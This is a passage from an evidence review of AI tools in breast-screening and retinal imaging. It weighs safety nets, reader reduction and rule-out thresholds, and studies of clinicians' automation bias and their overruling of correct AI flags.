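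Most of the remaining gap probably comes from timing. A German alert appears when one radiologist has read the mammogram as normal, and the other may not have read it yet. The Hungarian software checks only cases that have been through the whole process, so the easier cancers have already been found. Hungarian radiologists also recalled 7% to 8% of women before the software was used, compared with about 4% in the German control group, and a programme that recalls more women should miss fewer visible cancers. The two services also used different software on different populations, so the gap can't be divided precisely among these causes.

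The number of alerts per cancer is therefore a poor way to rank the two products. A service could improve this number by running the same software after one reader instead of two, without reducing the number of women whose cancer is missed.

The two services differed less in their recalls than in their alerts. Both recalled about three women for each cancer, because radiologists dismissed most of the false alerts. In Hungary, they dismissed 97% of all alerts. This spares women unnecessary tests, but the benefit depends on radiologists recognising the few correct alerts among many false ones, and they sometimes dismiss a correct one.

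### Would anyone have found these cancers anyway?

The claim by Eisemann and colleagues that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is too strong. The alert contradicts only one radiologist, and the other must have noticed some of these cancers. In Norway, almost a quarter of the cancers that screening found were noticed by only one of the two radiologists.

The comparison between the groups suggests that many of the safety net's 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Those cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the adjusted detection rate was 1.0 per 1,000 higher in the group that used the tool. Such a large difference would be hard to explain if a second reader would have found nearly all of them. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000, so a substantial share might have been found anyway.

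The Hungarian design gives a clearer answer because the 24 women had already received a final decision of "no recall", and in the pilots the service had told them so. Without the software, none of them would have been called back because of that screen.

It is less clear what would have happened to these women later without the safety net. Some would have noticed a lump before the next screen, and others would have had the cancer found at that screen, two years on. The safety net brings their diagnosis forward, which may in some cases allow milder treatment or save a life. In the Turkish data, the software had flagged earlier mammograms from 24 of the 105 women with cancer, on average about 30 months before the diagnosis. Seker and colleagues present this as time that could have been gained, which assumes that a radiologist would have accepted each flag and that further tests would have found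 the cancer at that stage.

These tools can also find cancers that would never have caused any trouble. Of the 204 cancers in the German safety net, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. DCIS made up 19% of all the cancers in the study. Some DCIS becomes invasive and some doesn't, and doctors can't reliably tell which, so finding more of it leads to some unnecessary treatment. The adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the groups. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with the early CAD software, at 1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9, but no more invasive cancer.

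The Hungarian cancers look more worrying, and so more worth finding, because 15 of the 18 whose type Ng and colleagues knew were invasive. But 18 cases are too few to say that Mia finds more dangerous cancers than Vara's software does.

A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, since screening is meant to prevent these cancers and a safety net is meant to catch them. Neither study followed the women for long enough to count them. Ng and colleagues report that the sensitivity of screening rose from 94.1% to 98.4% in routine use, but they had only two to nine months of follow-up, so the calculation did not yet include most of the cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed. The Dutch programme's sensitivity was 81% when interval cancers were counted.

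## What changes when the tool decides which cases get less human reading?

Unlike a safety net, which only adds human reading, some tools reduce it. They score every case, and the cases with low scores get less human reading. The output, "probably normal", is very simple. But, as with a missing mark, checking it means reading the whole image, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

How much of that check survives depends on what a hospital does with a low score.

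| Use | What happens to a low-scoring case | Who could still notice a missed disease |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the queue | A radiologist reads it after the high-scoring ones | The same people as before |
| One reader instead of two | One radiologist reads it | That radiologist |
| Rule-out | Nobody reads it | Nobody, until symptoms appear or the next screen |

The German study stopped short of rule-out, because radiologists still read the mammograms that the software had labelled "normal".

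Reordering the queue is the mildest change. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a test at one urban American facility of Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of cancer from her mammogram. Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms as high-risk, and staff offered those women an immediate reading. Of the 100 who accepted, 94 got one and 26 had further tests the same day. The time to a result fell by 99%, but any mammogram read immediately would get a quick result. The cancer rates are better evidence for the software. The women who accepted had 60 cancers per 1,000, compared with 2.3 per 1,000 among women without a flag. A woman with cancer and a low score loses little, since she still gets a full reading, perhaps slightly later.

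### One reader instead of two

The strongest evidence on dropping a reader comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within the Swedish screening programme. Half the women had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe this procedure:

1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10.
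2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second could see the first one's verdict, as is usual in that region.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists looked at the marks after reading the mammogram without them.
4. If a mammogram was in the top 1%, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

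About 92% of the women in the AI group had a score below 10, so radiologists did 44% fewer readings than in the control group.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
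|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), required in advance that the AI group have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group, a limit that took the saved work into account. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met this requirement.

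The trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* less carefully presents the 12% drop as a finding. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), but that difference is just as uncertain.

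The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. Based on the rates in the table, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If radiologists in the control group had found 75 extra harmless cancers, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 78% with no fewer interval cancers.

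Some of the extra cancers probably mattered. Lund University describes them as mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and many of these might otherwise have been found at the next screen. However, in the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, the kind that may never become invasive. The next screening rounds should help to settle this, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up later.

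### Was it the sorting or the marks?

In the MASAI trial, the software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but it also marked suspicious spots, displayed its scores and flagged the top 1% for recall. The trial compared this combination with ordinary double reading, so it cannot isolate the effect of removing a reader.

The interim results from Lång and colleagues at least show where the cancers were.

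| Score | Women | Readers | Marks available | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

Most of the cancers were in the small group of mammograms that still had two readers and also came with marks. Quite possibly, the marks helped radiologists find many more cancers there, while single readers missed a few among the lower-scoring mammograms that a second reader would have caught. The trial would then show a net gain without revealing that loss. To measure it, researchers would need a third trial group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the scores and marks.

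Giving low-scoring mammograms one reader instead of two probably misses few additional cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening, and the women with scores of 1 to 9 had far fewer cancers than average. But the remaining radiologist is no longer an independent check, because she knows the score. The trial's designers wanted radiologists to know it because they expected them to recall fewer healthy women when a case was marked low-risk. They concluded that the scores had not biased readers harmfully, since the rate of false alarms stayed the same. That result suggests that the scores didn't cause unnecessary recalls, but it doesn't test whether a low score made anyone overlook a cancer.

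Other trials use AI to replace one of the two readings for every woman. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial found 4% more cancers this way than with two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A British trial with 700,000 women is now testing the same replacement (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

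Cutting the number of readings by a given percentage reduces radiologists' total workload by a smaller percentage, because a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds to read and radiologists have many other duties. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres.

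MASAI's radiologists were also mostly very experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. They all worked at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. An update can improve the sorting of cancers that radiologists already find without helping with the ones they miss.

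### Clearing mammograms that nobody reads

Rule-out goes further by removing the last human reader. An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, found that software could cut the reading by 47% if radiologists accepted missing 7% of the cancers, or by 17% if they accepted missing 1%.

Newer software does much better. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara's software on Norwegian mammograms that had each been read by two radiologists. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 were interval cancers. The table shows what would have happened if the programme had cleared the lowest-scoring mammograms without a human reading. The last column covers only the mammograms added at each step.

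| Share cleared | Screen-detected cancers lost | Lost per 1,000 cleared | Lost per 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 107 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 423 | 0.46 | 2.2 |

The average loss stays low because the average includes the safest half of the mammograms. The last column is more useful to a programme considering going from 80% to 90%, because it shows the extra mammograms separately. They contain 2.2 screen-detected cancers per 1,000, more than a third of the rate in the whole programme (5.9).

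The software also makes different mistakes than people do. Of the 107 cancers lost at the 70% threshold, 12 had looked suspicious to both radiologists. Hovda and colleagues think the software should most likely have given these 12 a higher score. The lost cancers often appeared as masses or asymmetries, which are usually harmless, and radiologists judge them partly by comparing the new mammogram with earlier ones.

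A radiologist may also know things that the image doesn't show. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A programme in which radiologists stopped reading mammograms with these scores would need another way to act on reported symptoms.

### Which missed cancers should count against the software?

At the 70% threshold, the cleared group contains 732 cancers, of which radiologists had found 107. The other 625 are interval cancers, which the programme had already failed to diagnose at screening, so clearing those mammograms leaves the women no worse off and only the 107 are extra misses. When interval cancers are included in the total, the programme's sensitivity would drop by about 1.4 percentage points from 76.7%.

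More than a third of the interval cancers had a low score, so they still matter when judging what a low score means. The relevant number for a programme deciding whether to stop reading these mammograms is 107, but all 732 matter to a woman whose result is "probably normal", because she wants to know whether she has cancer.

This distinction only works on old data, where radiologists read every mammogram. Once they stop reading the cleared ones, a cancer they would have caught appears later, as an interval cancer or at the next screen, and no record shows that they would have caught it. Even if all 107 became interval cancers, the total among a million examinations would rise by only 6%, which would be hard to notice. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms wouldn't help much, because they could expect to find only one or two of these cancers in a sample of 10,000.

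A programme could try to make up for the lost cancers by also having radiologists act on the exams the software scores highest. Hovda and colleagues found 96 interval cancers that the software had placed in the top 1% and neither radiologist had found suspicious. If radiologists had acted on all 96, the gain would nearly have offset the 107 cancers lost at the 70% threshold. That is the best case, because some of the 96 were probably invisible at the time or in a different place from the one that raised the score.

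Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated splitting the reading of mammograms between a radiologist and the Vara software. The software cleared the mammograms it scored as confidently normal, sent the uncertain ones to the radiologist and flagged the most suspicious ones as a safety net. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher and a specificity 1.0 point higher than one radiologist, while the software correctly cleared 63% of all mammograms. However, the comparison was with one reader rather than two, and the simulation assumed that the radiologist would accept every flag. The data also contained no interval cancers, so the study could not test whether the safety net would find cancers that both readers had missed.

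### How to choose the threshold

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, turn this way of counting into a method for choosing a threshold. They use four quantities:

- The caseload reduction rate is the share of mammograms that radiologists no longer read.
- The gross false omission rate is the share of cleared women who have cancer.
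- The net false omission rate counts only the cleared women whose cancer a radiologist would have caught.
- The adjusted net false omission rate also subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists find because they have fewer mammograms to read.

If *N* is the number of cleared women, *L* the number of cancers lost among them that radiologists had caught, *M* the number of cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining mammograms, and *q* the share of *M* that they would now find, then:

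adjusted net false omission rate = (*L* − *q* × *M*) / *N*

Bernstein and colleagues tried this with Mirai's risk scores on 114,229 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, where 864 women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. With a threshold of 0.20, the software would clear 85,220 mammograms, or 75%. Among those women, 223 had cancer, a gross rate of 0.26%. Radiologists had missed 82 of these cancers and caught the other 141, so the net rate, which counts only the cancers they caught, is 0.17%.

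In the remaining mammograms, radiologists had missed 66 cancers. If they now found 30% of these, or about 20, the overall loss would fall from 141 to 121 cancers, and the adjusted rate would be 0.14%. Better reading can't make up for the loss at this threshold, because even if radiologists found all 66, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

A stricter threshold can avoid an overall increase in missed cancers, but how much work it saves depends on *q*. The table gives the largest reduction in work among the paper's thresholds that avoid such an increase.

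| Missed cancers that radiologists would now find (*q*) | Caseload reduction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 53% |

Nobody knows the true value of *q*, and Bernstein and colleagues use 30% only as an illustration. They have reason to expect some improvement, because radiologists would read fewer mammograms, cancer would be more common in those mammograms, and the radiologists would know that the software had not cleared these cases. But knowing this could also lead radiologists to recall more healthy women. At the 0.20 threshold, about 98% of the women whose mammograms they still read would not have cancer. The value of *q* may also change with the threshold, so a hospital can't assume that one measurement applies at every threshold.

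MASAI's finding that detection was 29% higher with AI does not fill the gap, because it compares the number of cancers found in two groups, whereas *q* is a share of the cancers that radiologists missed. MASAI's radiologists also had marks to help them. Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment in which radiologists read cases without AI and then with different rule-out thresholds.

The formula also leaves out the false alarms that rule-out would prevent. Radiologists had recalled 5,803 of the healthy women whom the software would clear at the 0.20 threshold. Rule-out would spare them that recall but miss 141 cancers that radiologists had caught, which is about 41 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgement and cannot be determined from a false omission rate.

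### What a cleared retina may still contain

A mammogram is used mostly to look for one disease, but a photograph of the retina can show many. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) simulated rule-out on 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. At least one author is affiliated with VUNO, which makes the software. The software looked for three diseases: diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels; retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein; and age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. If it found no sign of one of these diseases, no ophthalmologist in the simulation checked the photograph for that disease.

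Three retina specialists had already read every photograph. Park and colleagues judged each specialist's readings against those of the other two, leaving out the photographs on which those two disagreed.

| Disease | Photographs still needing review | Sensitivity, specialist alone | Sensitivity with rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
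| Macular degeneration | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

Sensitivity fell significantly for two of the three diseases. VUNO had set the thresholds on other data to catch 99% of cases, but with rule-out, sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy still fell by 3.3 percentage points. Raising the target to 99.5% reduced that drop to about one point with little extra work. For macular degeneration, the same change sent many more photographs to the specialists but recovered hardly any missed cases.

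The loss was smaller when the software cleared a photograph only if it was negative for all three diseases. Specialists then had to review 28% to 30% of the photographs, and their sensitivity for finding at least one of the diseases fell from 91.2% to 90.4%. A photograph flagged for one disease still reaches a specialist, who can notice another.

Park and colleagues examined 12 diseased photographs that this combined rule had cleared. Three showed damage from severe short-sightedness, which the software was not designed to detect. The specialists had apparently recorded this damage as macular degeneration because their form had no box for other abnormalities. The software correctly found none of its three target diseases in these photographs, but the patients had damaged retinas and would have received a negative result.

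Park and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss to such labelling problems. That seems too generous, since only three of the 12 photographs clearly had them. Others showed advanced diabetic retinopathy or severe scarring from macular degeneration. The software doesn't look for glaucoma, and the study didn't count glaucoma among the misses. A specialist who reads a photograph for one disease may notice another, but that can't happen if the software rules the photograph out and no specialist reads it.

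### A result without a specialist

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinal tool that gives results without a specialist, for use in primary care. Clinic staff photograph the eyes of an adult with diabetes, and the software checks for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, and those who test negative are tested again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

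Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, led the pivotal trial. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 had analysable results. The software's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%, measured against a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 174 of them and miss 26 at these rates. Those 26 would make up about 3.4% of the 754 people given a negative result.

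The harm from those 26 misses depends on what the patients would have done otherwise. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. For them, a test at the family doctor's office works like a safety net. It adds a check where there was none, and a miss leaves their retinopathy undetected, as it would have been without the test. But the same output works like rule-out for a patient who takes the test instead of seeing a specialist, because that patient loses an examination that might have caught the retinopathy, or glaucoma.

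## Do clinicians catch the tool's mistakes?

With most tools a clinician still makes the final decision, and the argument for simple outputs depends on her noticing when the tool is wrong. She may instead accept a wrong output even though the image or her own judgement contradicts it, which is automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes both this problem and the opposite one, "algorithmic aversion", in which she rejects a correct output. The error formula has an unknown for each: *d*, the share of the tool's errors that the clinician corrects, and *r*, the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules.

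### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

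| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists corrected about one in five wrong suggestions, and even the most experienced corrected fewer than half. Each of the three groups also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Since 30% of suggestions were wrong, copying every one would have given an error rate of 30%. The error formula gives a final error rate of about 38% for the least experienced group and 29% for the most experienced.

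Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms alone. If the 12 were unusually hard, that would explain part of the drop, though it could hardly account for a gap of 60 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, where radiologists use real tools. It isn't clear whether a lower error rate would make the drop larger or smaller. Radiologists may become suspicious when every third or fourth suggestion is wrong, but they may stop looking for mistakes if they see only one a month.

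AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a smaller experiment with real software, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with it, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category, a plausible mistake. For half of these cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and for the other half they read the mammogram first.

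When the wrong recommendation came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When it came second, they changed a correct first impression to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). Forming their own impression first therefore gave them very little protection, which is a concern for safety nets because they depend on the radiologist reading first. But a safety net can only add recalls, whereas the recommendations in Milan could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer.

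With heat maps, both figures fell by about half, to 18% and 17%. This is more encouraging than most of what critics have written about heat maps, but two features of the design may have made the maps look more helpful than they are. The radiologists saw the maps in the last of the three rounds, after they had already worked with the software once. The researchers also altered the recommendation but not the model behind it, so a map may still have highlighted what the unaltered model had found. When a tool makes a real mistake, its map and recommendation would tend to be wrong together.

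### A diagnosis from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heat maps on a model that was wrong in this way. In their randomised experiment, described in The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinician had to say whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, and 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

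Three of those six predictions came from a deliberately biased model, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). One version predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, but not the lungs. Another version linked heart failure to being overweight, and its heat map highlighted body fat.

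| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73% | 73% |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Most of the drop was in specificity, which means clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Showing them heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the maps obviously wrong and expected people to notice.

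In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the problem to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees colour over the collar bones has to know that the colour marks what drove the prediction and that pneumonia doesn't show there. Hospital clinicians read X-rays less often than radiologists do, which may be why the maps helped in Milan but hardly at all in this study. The participants were also filling in an online survey with no patient at stake, so they may have looked less carefully than they would on a ward.

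The model's output in this experiment was a diagnosis, close to the top of the semantic scale, and clinicians did badly when it was wrong. That fits the claim that diagnoses are hard to check, but it doesn't show that the semantic level caused the problem, because nobody in the experiment saw the same model's mistakes at a lower level, such as "fluid in the right lung".

### False marks and missing marks

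Experiments with marked spots, the simplest output, have had mixed results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who judged 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel. On some scans, the AI falsely marked harmless variants such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Experts could apparently see that a mark was false when novices could not, as one would expect if checking depends on being competent to judge the evidence.

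The software does more harm when it fails to mark a cancer, even when the readers are experts. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose mammograms that the software, made by Lunit, often got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

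Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers had already seen the same mammograms without AI, which should, if anything, have helped them the second time. They also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47), which suggests a less thorough search.

When the AI's marks were false, the readers' specificity was still higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). These mammograms were difficult, since unaided readers wrongly recalled about four in five of the women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The software had put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may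 have reassured the readers, in which case they were taking the software's advice more than catching its errors. Familiarity with the cases could also have contributed.

How much harm missing marks do in practice depends on how often the software misses a cancer. The invented tool flags 54 of 60 cancers. At the rates in this experiment, readers would find about four of the other six without AI but only about two with it. To make up for that loss, the marks on the 54 would have to help readers find at least two extra cancers, which is quite possible. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because Taib and colleagues chose their 14 missed cancers to study errors, but the drop in detection agrees with the older finding that missing CAD marks made radiologists less suspicious of visible lesions.

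So a low semantic level helps readers catch the tool's false marks but not the findings it misses. A false mark gives the reader a place to look, whereas a missed finding can only be caught by searching the rest of the image, which these ten readers did less well with the tool than without it.

### When clinicians overrule a tool that is right

The largest study of overruling comes from the British National Health Service (NHS). Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, of which 45,602 were suitable. They compared the original two human readers with the original first reader plus Google software that draws boxes around suspicious areas. Cases that needed arbitration went to pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers. Each pair saw the mammogram, any earlier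 ones and the two opinions, then agreed on a decision. One centre arbitrated only disagreements and the other arbitrated every recall, for a total of 8,732 cases.

The follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and those found at the next screen. Of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, the first reader or the software had flagged about 124 before arbitration, while the two human readers had flagged about 51. After arbitration, 31 of the 371 women in the software group would have been recalled, compared with 21 in the human group. Arbitration removed most of the advantage, and Warren and colleagues concluded that the software did not lead to earlier detection.

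One reader plus software was about as accurate overall as two readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% compared with 48.0%. Both figures are low because they count cancers that nobody had found at the time. The software roughly halved ordinary readings but more than doubled arbitrations at one centre, from 891 to 2,158, because its results differed from the first reader's more often than a colleague's had. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time still fell by 36% at that centre and 44% at the other.

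The published percentages make it possible to work out roughly how the arbitrators treated the software's flags.

| Woman's outcome | Flagged by the software | Overruled at arbitration | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screen | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer surfaced later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbitrators rejected 2,307 false alarms and 93 correct ones, or about 25 false alarms for each cancer. Warren and colleagues consider this a good performance on a very difficult task. The table also shows that the arbitrators were excellent at recognising the cancers that people had found anyway, but rejected flags on later cancers about as often as flags on healthy women. They therefore could not tell the software's correct flags from its false ones in the cases where it had something to add.

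Not all of the 93 decisions were mistakes in the ordinary sense. Warren and colleagues knew the exact site of the cancer in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the software had marked only wrong places. An arbitrator who saw nothing in those places was right about them, even though the woman had cancer. In 24 women the software had marked only the cancer, in 20 it had marked the cancer and other spots, and in the remaining 4, who had more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.

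The arbitrators were working outside their normal hours on old cases, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. But radiologists in routine care have also been reluctant to act on AI findings. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, commercial software read the mammograms of about 55,000 women as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the software had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. The recall rate was 38.6% when the software and one radiologist agreed, and 57.2% when two radiologists agreed.

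These percentages alone don't prove a bias against the software, because clinicians should recall fewer women after a flag that is more often false. The physicians who ignored their hospital's sepsis alerts could give the same reason. But DOTmed reports that the pattern held even though the software identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* adds that in earlier results from the trial, radiologists seemed to agree too readily with the software's wrong flags and too rarely with its correct ones.

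### Why a mark may not persuade

A radiologist will probably change her mind at once if the software marks a spiculated mass that she had overlooked. But a mark may not persuade her if the sign is barely visible, because she sees ordinary tissue with a box around it. Google's software didn't display the score behind each box or whether it had detected a mass or a group of calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium), so the arbitrators had no other evidence to weigh.

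The arbitrators also had good reasons to expect a false alarm. Leaving aside the cancers found at that screen, only about one flagged woman in 31 had cancer, compared with about one in five of the women actually recalled. Three quarters of the 93 overruled cases also had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all the software group's arbitrated cases. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, and the software doesn't look at earlier images. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said they found the software unreliable when there were earlier mammograms, and 12 said the same of calcifications, which it flagged too often. False boxes probably made the flags less convincing too, since the overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 each, compared with 0.12 for healthy women.

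A clinician who checks a tool's output by eye rejects whatever disagrees with what she can see. This is useful as long as she sees better than the tool. But when the tool responds to something too faint for her to see, she rejects its correct outputs along with the wrong ones, which is a problem for the idea that clinicians should be able to check a tool's output by eye.

Warren and colleagues hope that better explanations would persuade readers to accept more of the correct flags. They suggest naming the type of lesion, giving a confidence value for each box, using earlier mammograms, showing fewer false boxes, and telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer. Naming the lesion could help a reader find a visible sign, such as calcifications, but it can't do much for a sign that no reader can see. Explanations for images also still need improvement. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware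 Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists to assess heat maps for a muscle disease and found persistent gaps in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

A confidence value works differently because a radiologist can act on it without seeing anything suspicious herself. If her hospital knows from its records that one in five boxes above a certain score turns out to be cancer, she could reasonably recall a woman whose mammogram has such a box. She would be relying on the tool's record instead of checking its output, much as MASAI's radiologists did with the top 1% of scores. In these cases, a marked spot is no easier to check than a five-year risk score.

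Lowering the threshold can reduce missed cancers, but it usually produces more marks. Taib and colleagues advise developers to reduce missed cancers first, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. However, the arbitrators in London may have dismissed some cancers because too many false boxes surrounded them. Marks also lengthened readings in the eye-tracking experiment, from a median of 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

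### The comparison that is missing

The claim that simpler outputs are easier to check depends on comparing a finding with a diagnosis on the same cases, and none of these experiments did that. The closest evidence comes from two separate experiments. In one, very experienced readers ignored false marks on brain scans. In the other, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer for more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong category. This contrast fits the claim, but the experiments differ in the organ, the type of scan, the number of errors and the way they measured the effect, and the brain study had very few very experienced readers. The study by Taib and colleagues provides evidence against the claim, because missing marks misled experts even though marks are the output at the lowest semantic level.

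A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Models like IAIA-BL already predict the type of margin and the probability of malignancy from one image. Researchers could show one group of radiologists only the margin type, another only the probability, and a third both, with the same model errors included in every group's cases. If the model mistook a spiculated margin for a circumscribed one, the first group would see "circumscribed" and the second would see a low probability of malignancy.

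All three groups would then make the same final decision, whether to biopsy, so that their errors could be compared. The researchers could measure *d*, *r* and the time per case for each group. They should also include masses that the tool fails to mark, because readers seem to handle those errors worst.

### What a clinical team can test before adopting a tool

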